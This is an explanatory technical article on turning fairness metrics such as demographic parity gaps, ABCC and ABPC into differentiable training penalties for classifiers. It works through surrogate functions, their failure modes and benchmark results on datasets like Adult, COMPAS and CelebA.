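# Fairness Metrics as Training Penalties: When They Can Be Differentiated and Whether They Reduce Bias

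## What does it mean to use a fairness metric as a training penalty?

A fairness metric measures how differently a machine-learning model treats groups of people, such as men and women or younger and older applicants. Banks, insurers, employers and courts use such models to rank people, and a model trained only to predict accurately can reproduce the differences between groups in its training data. One way to reduce those differences is to add the metric to the prediction error as a penalty and train the model to lower the sum.

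### Scores, thresholds and gaps

For example, a bank may use a model to decide on loan applications. For each past borrower, the bank has some features (income, debts, employment), a true label Y, which is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not, and a group A, which is 0 or 1. The model turns a new applicant's features into a score S between 0 and 1, the predicted probability of repayment. The bank grants the loan when S is above a threshold t that it chooses. The decision D is 1 if the bank grants the loan and 0 if it refuses. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes most automated decisions about people using the same chain of features, prediction and decision rule.

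The rate gap is the difference between the two groups' shares of positive decisions at one threshold:

rate gap at t = | P(S > t | A = 0) − P(S > t | A = 1) |

The mean gap needs no threshold. It compares average scores:

mean gap = | E[S | A = 0] − E[S | A = 1] |

Here P is a probability, E is an average, and the bar inside the brackets means "among people with". Some papers use ΔDP_b for the rate gap and ΔDP_c for the mean gap.

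*Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example that can be read as four loan applications. Group 0 has scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and group 1 has scores of 0.45 and 0.65. With a threshold of 0.5, the bank accepts one of the two applicants in each group, so the rate gap is zero. With a threshold of 0.6, it accepts nobody from group 0 and one of two from group 1, so the rate gap is 0.5 (the paper's figure of 0.67 is an error). The mean gap is 0.10 at both thresholds because the scores don't change.

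The mean gap also fails to detect some disparities, as a second example from the same paper shows. Four members of group 0 score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, while all six members of group 1 score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so the mean gap is zero. But a bank with a threshold of 0.45 would accept only one of the five members of group 0 and everyone in group 1.

Both gaps measure departures from demographic parity, the requirement that predictions be statistically independent of group membership. For decisions this means equal approval rates:

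P(D = 1 | A = 0) = P(D = 1 | A = 1)

The requirement is stricter for scores. The two groups must have the same score distribution, which makes the rate gap zero at every threshold.

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed a different criterion, equalized odds, which compares only people with the same true label:

P(D = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(D = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

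They had two objections to demographic parity. A bank can satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Demographic parity can also rule out a perfect model. Suppose that 80% of group 0 and 60% of group 1 repay. A bank that predicted every repayment correctly would have a gap of 0.2 between the groups' approval rates, yet it would satisfy equalized odds exactly. Any penalty that pushes this gap towards zero must therefore introduce errors, however good the data and the optimiser are.

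The choice of criterion also affects profit. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to calculate what a lender would earn under each criterion if it could set a separate threshold for each race. The lender would make 69.8% of the maximum profit under demographic parity, 80.2% under equalized odds, and 92.8% under equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalized odds that applies only to people who repay.

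### The penalised objective

A model such as a neural network has many adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as θ. Training looks for parameters that make a loss small. For yes-or-no labels the usual loss is cross-entropy, which charges −log S for a borrower who repaid and −log(1 − S) for one who did not. A score of 0.9 thus costs about 0.1 if the borrower repays and about 2.3 if the borrower defaults. Gradient descent computes the gradient of the loss, that is, how fast the loss rises with each parameter, and moves all the parameters a small step in the opposite direction:

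new θ = old θ − η × gradient of the loss at old θ

The step size η is the learning rate. In practice, training repeats the step many times, each time using only a batch, a small random sample of the training data.

A penalty changes the quantity that these steps reduce:

L(θ) = prediction loss(θ) + λ × unfairness(θ)

Han and colleagues used this form to train the debiased models in their experiments, with cross-entropy as the prediction loss and the mean gap as the unfairness term. Gradient descent can use the mean gap directly because it is computed from average scores, which change smoothly with the parameters. The rate gap depends on yes-or-no decisions, so it needs a surrogate, a smooth function that replaces the decision.

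The penalty weight λ sets how much a reduction in the penalty counts against an increase in prediction loss. If λ is 1 and the penalty is the mean gap, reducing the gap by 0.01 offsets up to 0.01 of extra cross-entropy. If λ is 0, the result is the ordinary model. If λ is very large, the prediction loss hardly counts, and the easiest way to lower the objective may be to give everybody nearly the same score, which removes gaps of every kind but makes the model useless to the bank.

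There is no standard value of λ, because penalties come on different scales. In *FFB*, a benchmark of methods that act during training, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) tried weights from 0.2 to 4 for penalties on gaps between groups. For a penalty on the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, a measure of statistical dependence, they tried 50 to 1,000. Across most of their methods, a larger weight gave smaller gaps and lower accuracy. The loss of accuracy can be small. In *Retiring ΔDP*, a penalty on the mean gap between men and women in census income data cut that gap from 7.97 to 1.60 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 81.78% to 80.93%.

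### Metric, estimator and mitigation method

The phrase "optimising a fairness metric" runs together three different things.

Strictly, a metric is a property of the true distributions. The bank's rate gap is the gap among all the people who might apply, most of whom it will never see. Hardt and colleagues treat their criteria this way and deliberately set sampling error aside. With two groups, two labels and two decisions, there are only eight probabilities, and a reasonably balanced sample is enough to estimate them accurately. Baumann also distinguishes a criterion, which a model either meets or fails, from a metric, which measures how far the model is from meeting it.

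An estimator is a number computed from a sample. Suppose a bank approves exactly half of each group in the long run, so the true gap in approval rates is zero. In a sample of 100 applicants per group, it would still find a gap of five to six percentage points on average, by chance alone. Han and colleagues define estimation error as the difference between a metric's value on the sample and its value on the population, and they ask that the average squared difference stay below a bound.

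Even a sound metric can be hard to estimate from a small dataset. Estimating equalized odds requires enough people in every combination of group and label, which small datasets often lack. Han and colleagues' benchmark includes German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants from the 1970s. Over ten random splits of the data, an ordinary model's equalized-odds gap between age groups averaged 17.97 points, with a standard deviation of 10.71. The corresponding gap between men and women in a census dataset of 195,665 people was 3.38 points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. Part of that spread comes from retraining the model on each split, but a developer who had only one split of German Credit could hardly tell whether a method's good result was due to luck.

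A mitigation method is a complete procedure that changes how the model behaves. A penalty-based method includes a metric and an estimator, but it also requires choosing λ, the batch size, when to stop training and the threshold the bank will use afterwards. These choices affect the result. In the benchmark, for example, fairness usually fluctuated more than accuracy during training on tabular and image data, so stopping at a different point could give a different level of fairness. A wrong choice at the start also affects every later step. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, argue that a pipeline guided by too crude a measure may be counterproductive, for instance when it reduces an attribute with many values to two groups.

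The distinction matters for a claim in *Retiring ΔDP*, which proposes two metrics, ABPC and ABCC, that compare the groups' whole score distributions. The paper states that both are differentiable with respect to the model's parameters and "can be directly optimized". It argues that a smooth estimate of the score density is differentiable in the scores, and the scores are differentiable in the parameters, but this argument is about an estimator. The paper leaves developing a mitigation method to future work, and its experiments penalise the mean gap, not ABPC or ABCC.

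The *FFB* benchmark, also from 2023 and with the same first author, states that demographic parity and equalized odds "cannot be optimized directly" and uses differentiable gap penalties in their place. This is compatible with the other paper's statement, because *FFB* refers to criteria for yes-or-no decisions and the other paper refers to distributions of scores. Neither statement shows whether gradient descent on ABPC or ABCC would give a fairer model. It would do so only if the gradients were accurate enough on small batches, the improvement carried over to new people, and a lower value of the metric corresponded to less bias in the decisions themselves.

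### Before, during and after training

Methods for reducing bias fall into three families. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by giving some examples more weight. In-processing, which includes penalties, changes the training itself. Post-processing adjusts a trained model's scores or decisions without changing the model, often by setting a different threshold for each group. The survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found that in-processing was the most common. Of 341 publications, 212 used it, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing, with 70 combining more than one type. A bank that sets thresholds by group must know each applicant's group when it makes a decision, while a bank that trains its model with a penalty needs that information only during training.

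### Four datasets

Much of the experimental evidence on penalties comes from a few public datasets. The table lists four of them, with their sizes in Han and colleagues' benchmark.

| Dataset | Size | What the model predicts | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 people | income above $50,000 | gender, race |
| ACS-Income | 195,665 people | income above $50,000 | gender, race |
| COMPAS | 6,172 defendants | new arrest within two years | gender, race |
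| CelebA | 202,599 images | "attractive", "wavy hair" or "smiling" | gender, age |

Adult comes from a 1994 US census survey and has 48,842 rows before cleaning. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found it in 118 of 558 articles on fairness, more than COMPAS (81) or CelebA (16). Its weak point is the $50,000 income cut-off used to label people. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the data back to the original survey and showed that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. Nearly all the women in the data therefore have the same label, and a simple model classifies 92.7% of them correctly, compared with 85% of people overall. When Ding and colleagues moved the cut-off, the size of the gaps between groups and the accuracy lost in closing them changed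 considerably, so results on Adult depend partly on the cut-off.

They built ACS-Income as a replacement, using data from the American Community Survey, a much larger census product. The full 2018 version covers 1,664,500 people over 16 who worked at least one hour a week and earned at least $100. The benchmark uses a subset of this dataset, which keeps the $50,000 cut-off so that results stay comparable.

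The COMPAS dataset is named after a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compiled it to audit the tool, using defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Unlike in the loan example, a positive prediction here is unfavourable to the person. Fabris and colleagues point out clerical errors in the data and, more seriously, that the label records re-arrest rather than re-offence. If the police arrest one group more readily than another, a model can satisfy equalized odds on these labels and still treat people unequally given what they actually did.

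CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, each labeled by human annotators for 40 attributes. The usual task in fairness research is to predict "attractive", with gender as the group. This label is an opinion, and no real decision, such as a loan, depends on predicting it. Researchers use the dataset for a technical purpose, to test a penalty on a deep image network. An ordinary model in the benchmark had a rate gap between men and women of 52 percentage points on CelebA, compared with about 17 on Adult.

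## Why can gradient descent not use a gap in decision rates directly?

Each share in the rate gap is the number of approvals in a group divided by the group's size. Gradient descent depends on how the penalty changes when the model's parameters change very slightly, but such a small change almost never alters the number of approvals.

### Why the derivative is zero

Suppose a bank has data on 100 past applicants from each group. At a threshold of 0.5, its model approves 60 people in group 0 and 40 in group 1, so the rate gap is 0.20. Of all 200 scores, the closest to the threshold is 0.503. If a training step moves every score by less than 0.003, nobody crosses the threshold and the gap stays at 0.20. The derivative is the change in the gap divided by the change in the parameter, so it is zero. A larger step may move one applicant across the threshold, and then the gap jumps by 0.01.

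The chain rule gives the same result. In a group of n people,

approval rate = (1/n) × Σ step(Sᵢ − t)

where step(x) is 1 if x is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The derivative with respect to a parameter θ is

(1/n) × Σ step′(Sᵢ − t) × dSᵢ/dθ

The scores have ordinary derivatives, but step′ is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where it does not exist, so every term in the sum is zero. Adding λ times the rate gap to the prediction loss therefore does not change the gradient, and the model trains as if λ were zero, however large λ is.

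Accuracy is also a count, which is why models train on cross-entropy instead. Some methods, such as mixed-integer programming, search over the yes-or-no decisions directly, but *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that they require a lot of computation and scale poorly to large datasets.

The difficulty comes from working with a finite sample. In a whole population with a smooth score distribution, there are always some people right at the threshold, so the approval rate changes smoothly as scores move. How fast it changes depends on the density of scores at the threshold. Kernel density estimation, another way of smoothing, can estimate that density from a sample. Most methods replace the step itself with a smooth function, which is simpler.

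### The common surrogates

Let d be a person's signed distance from the decision boundary. It is positive if the model approves the person and negative if it refuses, and it is larger in size the further the person is from the boundary. For a model that computes scores as S = σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where σ is the sigmoid function, d is the raw output before that last step, and a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to d = 0. The decision is step(d). A surrogate φ(d) takes its place:

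surrogate value = | average φ(d) in group 0 − average φ(d) in group 1 |

In an example with two groups of four people, group 0 has distances of +3, −1, −1 and −1, and group 1 has +1, +1, +1 and −3. The model approves one person in group 0 and three in group 1, so the true rate gap is 0.5. The surrogates produce very different values for this gap.

| Surrogate | φ(d) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
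| True decision | step(d) | 0.50 |
| Linear | d | 0 |
| Convex-concave | min(0, d) | 0 |
| Log-sigmoid | log(1 + e^d) | 0 |
| Hinge | max(d + 1, 0) | 0.50 |
| Sigmoid | σ(d) | 0.12 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | tanh(d) | 0.64 |
| General sigmoid, w = 4 | σ(4d) | 0.47 |
| General sigmoid, w = 16 | σ(16d) | 0.50 |

With the linear surrogate, both groups average zero, which looks like perfect parity. This surrogate is equivalent to a well-known constraint from Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, who built it into logistic regression and support vector machines. They limited the covariance between group membership and distance from the boundary:

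covariance = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − ā) × dᵢ

Here aᵢ is a person's group (0 or 1), ā is the share of people in group 1, and N = N₀ + N₁ is the total number of people. Each member of group 1 has a weight of 1 − ā = N₀/N, and each member of group 0 has a weight of −ā = −N₁/N. Collecting the terms by group gives

covariance = (N₀N₁/N²) × (average d in group 1 − average d in group 0)

The data fix the factor in front, so limiting the covariance also limits the linear surrogate. For a linear classifier, this constraint is convex, which makes the best solution easy to find.

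*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) traces the hinge function to Wu and colleagues. The function gives the right answer here only by coincidence. If the person at +3 moves to +5, no decision changes, but the hinge value falls from 0.5 to zero.

The sigmoid stays between 0 and 1, as a decision does. It understates the gap because people near the boundary count as partly approved, with σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27. Since σ(d) is the score itself, the sigmoid value is also the mean gap, so penalising the mean gap is the same as penalising the rate gap at 0.5 through this surrogate. The hyperbolic tangent has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1. Halving its value for comparison gives 0.32, the same as a general sigmoid with w = 2.

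The general sigmoid, σ(wd), is Yao and colleagues' own proposal. A larger w makes the curve steeper and closer to the true step.

### The surrogate gap

Yao and colleagues derive the error of a surrogate by subtracting its value from the true gap. With signs kept and group 1 subtracted from group 0, the result is

surrogate gap = average of [step(d) − φ(d)] in group 0 − average of [step(d) − φ(d)] in group 1

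For the linear surrogate, each person's error is 1 − d if they are approved and −d if they are refused. In the example, the errors in group 0 are −2, 1, 1 and 1, which average 0.25. The errors in group 1 are 0, 0, 0 and 3, which average 0.75. The difference between these averages is −0.5, which is the whole of the true gap. Gradient descent lowers the surrogate value and is not designed to lower this difference.

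The formula also shows that, under the linear surrogate, errors grow without limit as people get farther from the boundary. If one applicant in a group of 100 moves from d = 2 to d = 52, the group's average rises by 0.5 even though no decision changes. With the hinge and log-sigmoid functions, errors also grow without limit on the approved side. The sigmoid's error never exceeds 0.5 and shrinks with distance, to about 0.05 at d = 3.

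Such people are common in real data. Yao and colleagues trained logistic classifiers on Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing, a dataset of 41,188 bank clients. People with outlying distances made up more than 5% of Adult and COMPAS but under 1% of Bank Marketing, and nearly all of them were on the positive side.

For a surrogate between 0 and 1, the error is easy to bound. If φ(d) is within γ of the true decision for everybody, each group's average error is between −γ and γ, so

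true rate gap ≤ surrogate value + 2γ

Yao and colleagues give a tighter bound, half the surrogate value plus γ. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) give the surrogate value plus γ in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*. Neither bound holds for a sigmoid. Suppose everyone in group 0 has a φ of 0.9 and is approved, and everyone in group 1 has a φ of 0.1 and is refused. Then γ is 0.1 and the surrogate value is 0.8, so the two bounds are 0.5 and 0.9, but the true gap is 1. Yao and colleagues' proof works for functions that run from −1 to 1, such as the hyperbolic tangent.

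They also compared the surrogates as penalties on a linear classifier. The table shows the average rate gap on test data, in percentage points.

| Penalty | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 19.2 | 28.1 |
| Linear | 6.0 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Log-sigmoid | 5.2 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Hinge | 5.1 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Sigmoid | 3.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| General sigmoid | 2.9 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

Even the linear surrogate removed at least two thirds of the gap on every dataset, so the failure in the worked example is possible but not usual for simple models. The bounded functions did better on Adult, where the general sigmoid left half as large a gap as the linear surrogate. On the other two datasets, the differences between surrogates were smaller than the standard deviations, which were around 2 points on COMPAS and 3 to 4 on Bank Marketing. All the penalties reduced accuracy by about 2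 to 4 points.

The same paper offers a correction for surrogates that grow without limit. The correction multiplies φ by a factor in one of the two groups and repeatedly updates the factor to keep the surrogate gap close to zero. On Adult, this lowered the linear surrogate's result from 6.0 to 5.3 points, but raised the result for the sigmoid, whose surrogate gap is already small, from 3.3 to 3.7.

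### When a relaxed constraint fails

*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) makes the strongest case against these substitutes by showing that a classifier can satisfy a relaxed constraint perfectly and still be very unfair by the original measure.

One cause is the intercept, the constant that a model adds to every person's d. Adding 2 to all eight distances in the example gives +5, +1, +1 and +1 in group 0 and +3, +3, +3 and −1 in group 1. Group 0's approval rate is now 0.25 higher than group 1's, where before it was 0.5 lower. Adding 4 instead gets everybody approved and closes the gap. The linear surrogate is zero in all three cases, because a constant raises both groups' averages equally. A bank that changes its threshold after training also shifts every d by a constant, so the gap can change while the linear surrogate stays the same.

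The linear constraint can also fail when the model is flexible. Lohaus and colleagues trained a kernel classifier on 1,000 people from Adult, varying both the fairness tolerance and the strength of regularisation, a term that keeps a model simple. Tightening the tolerance reduced the rate gap when regularisation was strong but had no effect when it was weak. Their explanation is that a flexible model can satisfy the linear constraint by changing d a great deal for a few selected people, while leaving nearly all decisions as they were. In this case, training itself produces the distant points that caused the earlier problem.

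Nonlinear replacements did not solve the problem. The convex-concave function min(0, d) follows the true gap more closely than the linear one, but optimising with it is not guaranteed to find the best solution. It also gives zero in the worked example.

*Fairness-aware Classification* (2018) developed another approach, which keeps the problem convex by using surrogates to turn the limit on the rate gap into convex constraints. In the version that Lohaus and colleagues examined, the hinge function bounds the gap from above and a matching concave function bounds it from below, so satisfying both constraints guarantees a limit on the true gap. But on their illustrative dataset, no classifier could satisfy both if the permitted gap was 1.13 or less in each direction. Since a rate gap can never exceed 1, no useful limit could be met.

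The method of Lohaus and colleagues still trains with a convex surrogate, but it keeps the sign of the gap, so increasing the penalty weight λ moves the model from favouring one group to favouring the other. They proved that, under mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with λ, so if the gap changes sign, it is zero at some λ in between. The method searches for that value by training on the surrogate with gradient descent and checking the true gap to decide when to stop.

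Harry Bendekgey and Erik Sudderth continued this work, including the study of outliers, in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* (2021), the source of the sigmoid and log-sigmoid surrogates. According to Yao and colleagues, the paper's theory mainly covers how fairness constraints can make the training loss degenerate and does not put an upper limit on the remaining unfairness.

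### Surrogates that are right in the limit

One theoretical reply to these criticisms is that some fairness surrogates have a property similar to one that justifies cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is also a surrogate, and statisticians accept it because, with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the number of errors. *SLIDE* (Kim, Ohn and colleagues, 2022) constructs a surrogate fairness constraint that can be computed efficiently and is asymptotically valid, meaning that the trained model comes to satisfy the original constraint as the sample grows.

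Song and colleagues worked out general conditions for objectives that combine an accuracy loss with a fairness loss. They began with the best possible decisions. For demographic parity, when the model knows each person's group, an ordinary classifier with a different threshold for each group makes these decisions. If false approvals and false refusals are weighted equally, the groups are of equal size and λ is 0.1, the thresholds are 0.55 and 0.45.

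A pair of surrogate losses is consistent if minimising the combined surrogate objective over all possible functions gives these same decisions. The test for consistency uses the slopes of the losses at d = 0. This works in ordinary classification with convex losses because the decision depends only on the sign of d, and the slope at zero shows which side of zero the minimum is on. The logistic loss has slopes of −½ for positive labels and +½ for negative ones, which balance exactly when both errors have equal weight. With a fairness term, the slopes of the two losses must be compatible, so checking each loss separately is not enough. Song and colleagues proved consistency for suitable versions of the logistic, hinge and exponential losses. They also derived an inequality that bounds how far the decisions are from optimal, given how far the surrogate objective is from its minimum.

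These results are compatible with the failures that Lohaus and colleagues found. Song and colleagues' consistency result applies to the whole population and a free choice among all functions, whereas a bank has a finite sample and a particular type of model. Consistency also means only that training finds the best compromise for the chosen weight λ, and that compromise may still have a large rate gap. The objective subtracts the fairness loss, which here measures how poorly the decisions would predict group membership. If that loss can grow without limit, the objective may have no minimum when λ is large.

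### Penalties on probabilities

Many software tools avoid the step function by computing the approval rate from scores. *FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) introduced one such tool, fairret, a library of penalties for the machine-learning framework PyTorch. Its penalties are exact if decisions are random and each score is the probability of approval. For example, if a bank approved each applicant with a probability equal to their score, a group's expected approval rate would equal its average score.

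Banks normally use a fixed threshold, in which case the penalty only approximates the fairness of the decisions, as Buyl and colleagues point out. The approximation can be poor. In the earlier example, both groups have an average score of 0.5, so a lottery would approve half of each group on average, but a threshold of 0.45 approves one in five of one group and everybody in the other.

The library has two types of penalty. One compares each group's average with the overall average, and its gradient pushes all the scores in a group up or down together. The other computes the closest set of scores that satisfies the criterion and penalises the distance to it, so its gradient differs from person to person. On four datasets, both types reduced violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity with little loss in how well the models ranked people, and the distance-based type did better. Both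 were much less effective for predictive parity, which requires that positive predictions be correct equally often in each group.

### Scaling the surrogate, and its price

Buyl and colleagues suggest a steeper sigmoid where the approximation is too rough, and Khatti and colleagues tested how much this helps. They used Adult and a dataset of 20,798 law students, with race as the group. Instead of a penalty, they used a hard constraint, which required the trained model's lower approval rate to be at least δ times its higher one. American employment guidelines use 0.8 for this ratio, the "four-fifths rule".

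They compared the sigmoid with a "smoothed step", a ramp with rounded corners that rises from 0 to 1 between d = −0.5 and d = 0.5. For each limit δ, they trained a model and calculated the ratio that its actual decisions achieved. Without scaling, models trained with the smoothed step nearly met the limits, while those trained with the sigmoid missed them by a wide margin. When they multiplied d by 50 before applying either function, the achieved ratio was close to the limit for both. These comparisons used the training data, and results on test data were similar.

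The unscaled sigmoid fails so badly because its inputs cover a narrow range. Khatti and colleagues measured distance as the score minus the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5, d can only be between −0.5 and 0.5. Over that range, the unscaled sigmoid rises only from 0.38 to 0.62. A model that approved all of one group and none of the other would still have a surrogate ratio of at least 0.61, so a minimum of 0.6 would never take effect. The unscaled smoothed step is almost equal to the score over the same range, so it constrains the ratio of average scores, which is much closer to the ratio of approval rates. With a scale of 50, the sigmoid rises from 0.1 to 0.9 between scores of about 0.46 and 0.54, and nearly everyone outside that range counts as a clear approval or refusal.

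The price is a weaker gradient for those same people. The slope of the general sigmoid is

φ′(d) = w × σ(wd) × (1 − σ(wd))

The surrogate's slope is w/4 at the threshold and shrinks roughly as w × e^(−w|d|) far from it. With w = 50, a person whose score is 0.2 above the threshold affects the gradient about 1/5,500 as much as someone exactly at the threshold. As w grows, the surrogate approaches the step function, whose gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined.

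The eight-person example shows both effects. With w = 1, the surrogate value is 0.12, far too low, but the slope at d = 1 is 0.20, which is enough to guide training. With w = 4, the value is 0.47 and the slope is 0.07. With w = 16, the value is correct to six decimal places, but the slope is about 0.000002, which gives gradient descent almost no information about how to reduce the gap.

Khatti and colleagues found that scaling did not make training harder, and larger scales gave better results. This may be because an untrained network tends to give scores close to 0.5, where the scaled function is steepest, so the constraint can act before people's scores move away from the boundary. Their experiments relied on a specialised optimiser, and on the Adult dataset, runs with the smoothed step averaged 380 minutes on a laptop processor, compared with 149 for the covariance constraint. Yao and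 colleagues, however, warn that too large a w makes training difficult. They tried values of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, choosing the one that gave the fairest decisions on validation data.

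## What do metrics that compare whole score distributions measure?

Metrics that compare whole score distributions measure departures from the stricter, score-based form of demographic parity, which *Wasserstein Fair Classification* (2019) calls strong demographic parity. They cover every threshold, whereas the surrogates in the previous section each use only one.

### ABCC and the maximum gap

A group's cumulative distribution curve gives the share of its members who score x or less:

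F₀(x) = P(S ≤ x | A = 0) and F₁(x) = P(S ≤ x | A = 1)

The bank approves everyone above t, so the approval rates are 1 − F₀(t) and 1 − F₁(t). The rate gap at t is therefore |F₀(t) − F₁(t)|, the vertical distance between the two curves. Two metrics summarise this distance:

ABCC = ∫₀¹ |F₀(x) − F₁(x)| dx

maximum gap = the largest value of |F₀(x) − F₁(x)| for any x

ABCC is the area between the curves. Since thresholds run from 0 to 1, this area equals the rate gap averaged over all thresholds with equal weight. *Wasserstein Fair Classification* used the same average as a measure of disparity four years before Han and colleagues named it ABCC. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, trace the maximum gap to a 1933 paper by Kolmogorov.

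The earlier example with eleven people shows how the two differ. Group 0 has four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9, and group 1 has six scores of 0.5.

| Threshold | Approved in group 0 | Approved in group 1 | Rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 20% | 100% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 0.9 and above | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The maximum gap is 0.8, and ABCC is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. The mean gap is zero because group 1 is ahead at low thresholds and group 0 is ahead at high ones, so the same two areas have opposite signs and cancel out.

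In the earlier example with four people (0.35 and 0.55 in group 0, 0.45 and 0.65 in group 1), the rate gap is 0.5 for thresholds between 0.35 and 0.45 and between 0.55 and 0.65, and zero elsewhere, so the maximum gap is 0.5. ABCC is 0.10, the same as the gap in mean scores, because group 1's rate is never lower than group 0's at any threshold.

A penalty on the mean gap can make the curves cross. On ACS-Employment, a census dataset of 3.2 million people, Han and colleagues used such a penalty to cut the mean gap between men and women from 6.73 to 0.39 percentage points. ABCC fell only from 7.12 to 3.30 points, so most of the remaining disparity did not show up in the mean gap.

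The maximum gap is the largest difference between the two groups' chances of approval at any threshold the bank could choose. ABCC is the average size of that difference over all thresholds between 0 and 1, weighted equally.

### ABCC as a distance between scores

ABCC also has a meaning that does not involve thresholds. The area between two curves is the same whether one slices it vertically or horizontally, so

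ABCC = ∫₀¹ |F₀⁻¹(q) − F₁⁻¹(q)| dq

Here F₀⁻¹(q) is the score at rank q in group 0, so F₀⁻¹(0.5) is the group's median score. The formula pairs each applicant with the applicant at the same rank in the other group and averages the differences between their scores.

This is the Wasserstein-1 distance. As Gibbs and Su explain, it equals the smallest average distance that scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. In the eleven-person example, 80% of group 0 would move from 0.4 to 0.5 and the other 20% from 0.9 to 0.5, which gives 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 again. This interpretation is useful when a bank also uses scores to set interest rates, because the size of a score difference then affects what people pay.

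### ABPC and MADD

A density curve f shows how thickly a group's scores lie around each value. ABPC is the area between the two density curves:

ABPC = ∫₀¹ |f₀(x) − f₁(x)| dx

Han and colleagues call this the total variation distance, but Gibbs and Su define that distance as half the integral and note that some authors use twice their definition. By the usual definition, then, ABPC is twice the total variation distance. The halved version has a direct meaning:

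ABPC / 2 = the largest value of | P(S in B | A = 0) − P(S in B | A = 1) | for any set of scores B

The set B can combine separate ranges, such as all scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and all scores above 0.8, and does not have to be everything above a threshold. Half of ABPC is also the smallest share of one group whose scores would have to change for the two distributions to match.

For the person being scored, ABPC measures how much the score gives away about group membership. If the groups are equally large, the best possible guess of someone's group from their score is right with probability ½ + ABPC/4. That is 50% when ABPC is 0 and 100% when it is 2. In the eleven-person example no score occurs in both groups, so a score always reveals the group and ABPC is 2. (Eleven separate scores have no density curve, so this figure adds up the differences between the groups' shares at each score: 0.8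 + 0.2 + 1.)

MADD applies the same idea to histograms. Verger, Fan and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Study on Evaluating and Mitigating Algorithmic Unfairness*, developed it for models that predict whether students will pass a course. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into m bins of equal width and compare the share of each group in each bin:

MADD = Σ |d₀ₖ − d₁ₖ|, summed over the bins k = 1 to m

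Here d₀ₖ is the share of group 0 whose scores fall in bin k. MADD is 0 if both groups fill the bins in the same proportions and 2 if they share no bin. When a model predicts student success, MADD measures how differently it spreads the two groups over bands of predicted success. Verger and colleagues prove that MADD equals the area between the two histograms, and so estimates the area that ABPC measures.

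MADD depends on the width of the bins. In one example from Verger and colleagues, it is 1.18 with ten bins and 1.19 with twenty. The width can matter far more when there are few people. For the eleven scores above, MADD is 2 with ten bins, 0.4 with five and 1.6 with two. The researchers therefore calculate MADD for many widths, 1,000 in their simulations, and look for a range over which it hardly varies.

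### How the metrics relate

For any two score distributions,

mean gap ≤ ABCC ≤ maximum gap ≤ ABPC / 2

The mean gap cannot exceed ABCC, because opposite differences cancel only in the mean gap. ABCC is an average of rate gaps, so it cannot exceed the maximum gap. The maximum gap is the largest difference over sets of the form "scores above t", so it cannot exceed half of ABPC, which is the largest difference over all sets. In the eleven-person example, the mean gap is 0, ABCC is 0.16, the maximum gap is 0.8 and half of ABPC is 1.

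The chain can also be used to check published numbers. For an ordinary model on the CelebA photographs, Han and colleagues report a rate gap of 0.42 and an ABPC of 0.44, but an ABPC of 0.44 would allow a rate gap of at most 0.22. The rate gap is a simple count, so the ABPC, which is estimated from smoothed densities, is probably much too low. This may be because their code adds up the densities only between 0 and 1 and loses whatever part of the smoothed curves falls outside that range.

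ABCC can be small even when the maximum gap and ABPC are large. If everyone in group 0 scores 0.500 and everyone in group 1 scores 0.501, ABCC is 0.001, but the maximum gap is 1 and ABPC is 2.

### Sufficiency and fidelity

Han and colleagues propose two criteria for a good measure of demographic parity. Sufficiency requires the metric to be zero if and only if the scores are independent of group membership. Fidelity requires the metric to stay the same when an invertible function rescales all the scores, for example when a bank squares them. They reason that changing the scale of a model's scores should not make the model look more or less fair.

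| Metric | Range | Sufficiency | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0 to 1 | no | no |
| Rate gap at a fixed threshold | 0 to 1 | no | no |
| ABCC | 0 to 1 | yes | no |
| Maximum gap | 0 to 1 | yes | yes, if T keeps the order of scores |
| ABPC | 0 to 2 | yes | yes |
| MADD with fixed bins | 0 to 2 | no | no |

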